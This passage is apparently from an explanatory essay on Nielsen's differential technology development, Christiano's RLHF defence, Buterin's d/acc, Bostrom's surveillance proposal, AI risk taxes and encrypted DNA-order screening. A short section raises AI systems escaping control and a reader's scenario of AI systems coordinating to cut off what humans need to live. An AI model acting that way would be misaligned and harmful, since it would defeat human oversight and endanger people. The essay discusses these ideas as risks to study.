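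Christiano argues that researchers needed to get basic methods working before they could make progress on harder alignment problems, partly because many more ambitious methods use the same ingredients. He also thinks RLHF did little to speed up AI, because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He adds that delay might be harmful if it leads to faster and more abrupt progress later. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

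A commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily use. He thought people had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

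Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". Christiano's point that companies would soon have developed RLHF without him is a good one, but it weakens his own case, because they would soon have got its safety benefits without him too. His work gave researchers some extra time to study the method and its failures. Whether that justified speeding up AI by a few days depends on how much they learned, which is hard to measure. Christiano's estimate also covers one person's work over about three years, while Nielsen is worried about a whole field that companies now pay for. Christiano's essay leaves the stability problem unresolved, and that problem would remain even if alignment research had no effect on the speed of AI progress.

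Nielsen argued in his April 2025 essay that people focus too much on AI systems escaping human control, which he sees as one case of the broader danger from recipes for ruin. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader raised a different objection, that AI systems could take over without any cheap, destructive invention. People might put them in charge of ordinary robots and infrastructure, and the systems might then act together to cut off what humans need to live. This would take enormous resources, so it isn't a recipe for ruin in the usual sense.

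The reader is right by Nielsen's own definition. In December 2024 he wrote that a very large and expensive rogue ASI would *not* be a recipe for ruin, because of the expense. The distinction matters because alignment work directly addresses the risk of a takeover, even if it does little about cheap weapons. Another reader pointed out that countries should coordinate the development of ASI if people can control it, but may need to stop it if they can't.

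Others hoped that an aligned ASI would refuse to develop technologies that human institutions couldn't handle. But that refusal would not restrain other people's ASIs unless the first ASI could stop them, and then somebody would have to decide who controlled the first ASI.

Another complaint was that it's hard to tell what the 2025 essay recommends. This is fair, since it names DTD and two similar programmes without defining them. The December 2024 essay is clearer, at least for individuals. It recommends that they work on non-market safety and not join a company building human-level or superhuman AI unless the company makes major sacrifices for that kind of safety.

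### Taxing the danger

Nielsen also considers changing what is profitable. Economists' standard remedy for harm to third parties is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the seller for the damage. In an invented example, AI product A earns its maker 100 and causes 150 in harm to other people, while product B earns 80 and causes 20 in harm.

| Tax | Maker of A keeps | Maker of B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 |
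| Equal to the harm | −50 | 60 |
| A tenth of the harm | 85 | 78 |

Without a tax, A is more profitable than B, even though it does more harm than good. A tax equal to the harm makes B more profitable, but if officials assess the harm at a tenth of its true size, A is ahead again. If they underestimate both harms in the same proportion, they need to count only a little more than 15 per cent of the damage to keep B ahead. But the more dangerous product's harm may also be harder to detect. If officials correctly charge B 20 but notice only 30 of A's 150, A makes 70 after tax and B makes 60.

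Carbon emissions are much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, but governments still disagree widely about their cost. Nielsen gives rough US estimates of $50 per tonne under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. He finds the fourfold gap between the two Democratic presidents especially striking, because party politics doesn't explain it.

To tax AI for its risks, officials would have to price dangers that nobody has discovered yet. For an ASI capable of wiping out humanity, the correct tax would be essentially unlimited, which amounts to a ban. The tax would also fall on people who use AI harmlessly, though Nielsen replies that the money they pay for AI helps fund the development of more dangerous systems. He suggests starting with narrow taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities, and learning from them. This seems sensible, but narrow taxes would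 mostly cover harms that people can already see.

### Has a "Great Realignment" already begun?

Nielsen suggests that society may have been working on its underinvestment in safety for half a century. Economic growth slowed around 1970, which the economist Tyler Cowen called the Great Stagnation. Another economist, Robert Gordon, explains the slowdown by arguing that the most important technologies, such as the internal combustion engine and refrigeration, can be invented only once, and that most of them arrived or became widespread between 1870 and 1970. Nielsen thinks another cause may be that society became more careful. Companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and DDT with little oversight, whereas new products now often must satisfy demanding regulators. He calls this possible shift the Great Realignment.

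The two explanations can both be true, and Nielsen offers his only as plausible. Comparing industries could test it. If regulation is a large part of the cause, progress should have slowed most in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and least in fields such as software. Gordon's explanation doesn't predict that pattern. Even if Nielsen is right that caution slowed growth, that alone isn't DTD, which requires society to slow dangerous technologies *more* than protective ones, and a regulator that delays a vaccine as long as a toxic pesticide doesn't do this.

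### Seven proposals

Near the end of the DTD essay, Nielsen lists seven things people could work on, and notes that conventional safety engineering is missing:

- self-sustaining space colonies, which would be isolated from some of the destructive technologies on Earth;
- a venture capital fund for DTD;
- "AI Safety Watch", a relentless blog that would analyse AI safety incidents and eventually build a database of them;
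- ways to create new research fields faster, since researchers have struggled to establish fields that study catastrophic risks;
- brain-computer interfaces, if they are well designed;
- mechanisms for funding public goods and solving other collective problems;
- a company that would develop ASI specifically for DTD.

A specialized venture fund could build expertise and relationships with suitable founders and investors. But an ordinary fund has to make a profit, so it would tend to choose the kinds of safety that customers already pay for. Nielsen's more interesting suggestion is to put money from Pigouvian taxes into the fund, as some people propose using carbon taxes to pay for carbon removal. The fund could then support protection that would never make a profit. It would eventually need another source of money, because a tax that succeeds in driving out dangerous products brings in less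 and less.

The public-goods mechanisms address a different problem, which is that people are tempted to let others pay for safety that benefits everybody. If a city installs a system to detect new pathogens, even people who paid nothing benefit. One mechanism Nielsen lists is the dominant assurance contract. Suppose 100 people would each gain 50 from a detector that costs 3,000. An organizer asks each of them to pledge 30, and promises that if anybody declines, those who pledged will get their money back plus 2. A person who pledges gains 20 if everybody else pledges, and 2 if somebody else declines. Declining gains nothing in either case, so pledging is the better choice and the detector gets built.

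He also mentions the "liberal radical" mechanism, which Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl designed. It adds up the square roots of the individual donations to a project and squares the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, with $9,900 of it from a common pool. If one person gives $100, the project receives only that $100. The formula rewards broad support, but somebody has to fund the pool, and one person could collect the larger sum by donating $1 under each of 100 false identities.

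Both mechanisms help when people know what they want but won't pay for it alone. They help much less with dangers people don't recognize, because nobody will pledge money against a threat they haven't heard of or don't believe in. Of the seven proposals, AI Safety Watch addresses unrecognized dangers most directly, and it would probably also be among the cheapest.

Very few people have published responses to the essay. One person who shared it on a forum called it a great post but was a bit sceptical of the proposals, and didn't explain why. Most of the detailed criticism concerns the 2025 essay.

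Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a recent programme that deliberately favoured defence, disclosed far more software flaws once they had early access to a powerful AI model. In Nielsen's terms this was mostly market-supplied safety, because the participants were largely repairing their own products and had good commercial reasons to do so. A programme that pays for protection nobody can sell, such as a city-wide pathogen detector, would be a harder test of his ideas.

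## Can Buterin's d/acc or surveillance handle dangers that have no good defence?

The companies in Project Glasswing could protect themselves because engineers can usually fix a software flaw once they find it. A recipe for ruin might leave no time for a fix. To prepare for dangerous inventions, Vitalik Buterin wants to spread defences as widely as possible, while Nick Bostrom considers almost the opposite approach, giving governments far more power to watch and stop people. Nielsen was dissatisfied with both and sketched an alternative.

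### Defence without a central authority

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), two days before Nielsen published his notes. He describes it as a rebranding of DTD with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He adds the condition that people should be able to defend themselves without handing more power to a central authority. A vaccine that any country can make from published instructions meets this condition, but a missile shield operated by one superpower doesn't.

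Buterin thinks free government depends partly on how hard it is to attack people. He credits mountains, along with good political strategy, for the survival of a country as loosely governed as Switzerland, which devolves a lot of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He makes the same argument about the anarchist societies of Zomia, an upland region of Southeast Asia, and gives the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. These examples are weak evidence, since plenty of mountainous countries have been neither free nor peaceful. But the mechanism is plausible, because people who are easy to attack have more reason to accept a powerful protector, who may then be impossible to remove.

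Buterin's other argument comes from an experiment in funding public goods. He proposed letting donors also pay to take money away from projects they considered harmful, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work, so they often leave such decisions to a board. Defensive technology reduces the number of these decisions. If a country can make vaccines quickly, it has less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

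Buterin also distrusts plans that rely on a small group using "extreme and opaque power" wisely. Rulers of large empires used to have limited attention, which left some places fairly free. AI could remove that limit by interpreting surveillance records for them. In nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to letting a single group monopolize it. Nielsen sympathizes, but notes that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their opposition to centralization is unsurprising.

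### Making safety pay

Nielsen first complains that d/acc doesn't explain how to make safety more profitable. Buterin encourages developers to build profitable things that also help humanity, but Nielsen thinks appealing to values won't produce enough of a public good. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he believes the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Presumably, companies would then invest more in preparing for the next pandemic. But higher prices could have kept vaccines from people who needed them, so a government prize might be a better way to pay the makers.

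Buterin addressed this problem in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He admits that his earlier method of matching small donations can favour projects that campaign well over obscure software that everybody relies on. In his newer method, "deep funding", jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the answers for all the other projects, and the system uses the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. This may divide money more sensibly, but somebody still has to provide it.

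Buterin would make users of AI legally liable for the damage they cause, and probably also the companies that develop the systems or offer them as a service. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital with badly protected computers would then have a financial reason to secure them, even if most of the harm fell on other people.

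Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, so it has far too little reason to prevent the disaster. Buterin also concedes that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

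### Power for the people who build things

Nielsen also thinks d/acc would continue to shift power to people who build technology. Open-source software doesn't solve this. In principle he can modify his web browser, but in practice he is stuck with what its developers give him, and most people have even less choice. An ASI might rewrite the browser for him, but he expects this to return only some of the lost control, because specifying exactly what you want is a rare skill.

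In his 2025 essay, Buterin wants public funding to make vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and other important technologies less dependent on proprietary companies. He also notes that writing software has become much easier, which supports the more hopeful view. These are good answers to the question of who owns a technology, but weaker answers to Nielsen's main concern, which was who understands it well enough to change it.

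### What d/acc can do about recipes for ruin

The day after publishing his notes, Nielsen added what he called his one major overall concern. D/acc seemed "very sensible" to him if no recipes for ruin exist. If they do, he thought it was a good start but left open how to avoid discovering them. He thought ignorance was likely the only sensible way to govern such knowledge.

This slightly understates what d/acc can do, because defences built in time can remove some of these dangers. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, when buildings already filter their air and people carry testers that detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of people put on masks when their testers beep and stay home if infected, and the disease dies out within two months.

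Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice and each of them infects 80 per cent fewer others, the average falls to 0.78. An outbreak shrinks when this average is below 1. But if each case would normally infect ten others, the same defences reduce the average only to 2.6, and the disease keeps spreading.

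Buterin's optimism about technology relies partly on history. He writes that people have often fixed a technology's problems in its next version, as they did with smog. But a recipe for ruin might leave nobody to build the next version.

Buterin's 2025 essay does offer a way to gain time. He was responding to AI safety researchers who thought human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build defences. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies. The signatures would apply to all the hardware at once, so nobody could quietly exempt military hardware.

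The plan doesn't fit easily with a programme that avoids central control, because all three bodies must sign and any one of them could shut down the world's industrial AI hardware by refusing. Buterin limits the danger by leaving out consumer devices and by making it impossible to favour one user over another. He calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now. A pause might delay the discovery of a recipe for ruin, but it wouldn't help against one already published.

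Keeping a dangerous recipe secret is difficult because somebody has to know roughly where it might be found in order to hide it. Bostrom, whose "easy nukes" story shows how such secrets get out, regards censorship as a stopgap at best. Once people know the recipe, the remaining option is to stop them from using it.

### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom asks what a government could do if everybody knew an easy way to destroy a city and the materials were everywhere. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy one and couldn't be deterred. In a population of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. He estimates that halving this group by making people less violent might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, since some weapons would be so destructive that a single user would be enough.

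Bostrom therefore considers two larger changes. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop practically anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time and pass suspicious activity to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI systems watch for abuse by the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, they would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

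The second is global governance strong enough to make every country take part. If one malicious release could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else, even if it refused because it valued their privacy. A global authority could also stop states from using such weapons against each other, which domestic surveillance can't do.

Even very accurate surveillance would be oppressive and imperfect on this scale. Suppose the system catches 99.9 per cent of 8,000 plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, a thousand for each plotter, and still miss eight plotters.

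Nielsen notes that Bostrom repeatedly calls this an extreme solution. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom uses the phrase "extreme measures" for a crash programme of universal surveillance, and for locking people up because of unreliable signs that they might attack. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to express unpopular views, and that a bad world government might be impossible to replace. He argues that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason to build these powers, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, but he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

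Nielsen doubted in 2023 that any benefit would justify the harm, and suspected there were other solutions. A year later he added that surveillance itself often leads to bad outcomes, because knowing what people are doing gives the watcher great control over them. Buterin rejected the freedom tag in 2025 on the related grounds that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He pointed out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

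Buterin's criticism is strong because a system for stopping small groups can't easily stop the small group that runs it. But it doesn't answer Bostrom's question of what else would stop thousands of people who wanted to use a recipe for ruin. In 2023 Buterin himself wrote that somebody would eventually create superintelligent AI unless a world government could detect and stop every small group working on it.

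### Provably beneficial surveillance

As an alternative, Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could prevent catastrophic threats while preserving or strengthening liberal values. He proposed the idea in December 2023 in response to researchers who wanted to build provably safe AI, which he thought would help only if good actors built all the ASIs.

Nielsen uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, which would include mathematical proofs where they are possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't mean that anyone could prove mathematically that a surveillance system was good for society. For example, cryptographers might prove that an official can't read a file without a key, under stated assumptions about the encryption, but not that the official will use the key wisely.

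The practical safeguards would come mainly from a separation of powers. Courts already limit the police by requiring search warrants, and Nielsen wants to extend this idea with new institutions and cryptography. The institutions would audit one another and have incentives to expose one another's abuses. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight or competition, because this suggests that many obvious improvements are still untried.

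When people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance inevitably leads to totalitarianism, he replies that a totalitarian system wouldn't meet the definition of provably beneficial surveillance. That is true, but the definition doesn't show that anyone could build a system that meets it. DNA synthesis is a more useful test because people already monitor it.

### Screening DNA orders

A customer can send a DNA sequence to a specialist company, which makes the DNA and mails it. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium did about 80 per cent of this work. They had voluntarily agreed to check their customers and to compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens. If a customer without permission ordered something too similar to a pathogen in the database, the company would refuse the order and report it to law enforcement.

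These checks leave sensitive information with the companies, which kept every order for at least eight years and were not required to encrypt the records. The records could reveal a customer's research plans to the company, a hacker or a spy. Researchers have proposed using cryptography to limit this risk, and the SecureDNA collaboration has built a prototype that uses some of their ideas.

| | Consortium practice in 2024 | Proposed system |
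|---|---|---|
| Company making the DNA | Sees the order and can store it unencrypted | Sees the order, but can't routinely read the stored record |
| Central screening service | No encryption requirement | Checks an encrypted order without learning the sequence |
| List of dangerous sequences | Draws partly on public sources | Stays secret, even when trusted parties update it |
| Outside authority | Receives reports of refused orders | Can unlock a matching record after an outbreak |

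If a new pathogen started spreading, investigators would check whether it matched anything in the encrypted records. If it did, an independent authority could provide a key, like a search warrant, to decrypt that record and identify the customer. Everyone else's orders would stay private. This would help with a problem Buterin raised in 2023, that nobody may be able to tell who created an artificial plague.

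The authority with the key would have a lot of power, but cryptographers can divide a key among several institutions. Suppose each of five keyholders has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse it. If using the key requires any three of the five, the risk of abuse falls from 10 per cent with a single keyholder to below 1 per cent, and two keyholders who refuse can't block a legitimate investigation. But this assumes the keyholders are independent, and one government might be able to pressure all five. Nielsen similarly notes that somebody with a gun can force people to give up their keys.

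Unlocking the records would also come too late to prevent the first outbreak. The risk of being identified might deter many people, but not the people Bostrom worries about most, who would accept their own destruction.

### Nielsen's own difficulties

Watchers can see a dangerous activity without understanding it. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project in 1945. The scale and secrecy would suggest that the project was important, but without modern physics the visitor wouldn't know why anybody wanted so much enriched uranium. In the Second World War, German commanders saw British radar stations but underestimated their importance to air defence and put too little effort into destroying them. ASI could make this problem much worse if it gave attackers a deeper understanding than the watchers had.

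Privacy protections add to the difficulty, because a screening service that can't read an order can still check it against a list of known dangers, but no curious employee can notice that it looks odd. Encrypted records partly make up for this, because investigators can search them later for dangers that nobody recognized at the time. Nielsen thinks it matters most that defenders learn faster than attackers. He suggests that small, harmless misuses could help by keeping the screeners alert, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system.

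Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. Kevin Esvelt has criticized a government agency's researchers for planning to publish a list of animal viruses ranked by the threat they pose. Such a list could be as useful to a terrorist as to a vaccine developer. Keeping the list of dangerous sequences secret would help, but the experts who compile it would still know its contents. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to American media and political offices and killed five people. The FBI announced in 2008 that it believed the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation and whose job had given him both expertise in anthrax and access to it.

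Finally, surveillance concentrates power even when the watchers are honest. A divided key would help control who reads the records, but somebody also decides which sequences are on the list, and the public can't easily challenge a secret list. If officials added harmless sequences to obstruct a rival's research, customers might see only that a company had refused their orders. Outside auditors could check the list, but few people have the expertise. This brings back Nielsen's worry about technologists, since most citizens would have to take a few specialists' word that the guarantees were sound.

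### A last resort that takes years to build

Nielsen calls provably beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort" and says it was the most unpleasant part of his 2024 essay to write. He believes a long-run solution will probably require more and better surveillance, but that under existing forms of governance this surveillance might be as bad as the dangers it is meant to prevent.

Bostrom's argument about timing makes it difficult to keep surveillance as a last resort. A system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, but after somebody published a recipe for ruin, a government might have only hours or days to respond. It would therefore have to build the system before it knew whether the danger was real. Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but he admits that even this could make oppression more likely, since a future government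 could switch it on.

DNA screening is much easier to justify in advance because it monitors one activity rather than everyone's lives. Society can also test its safeguards now, while most failures would still be survivable.
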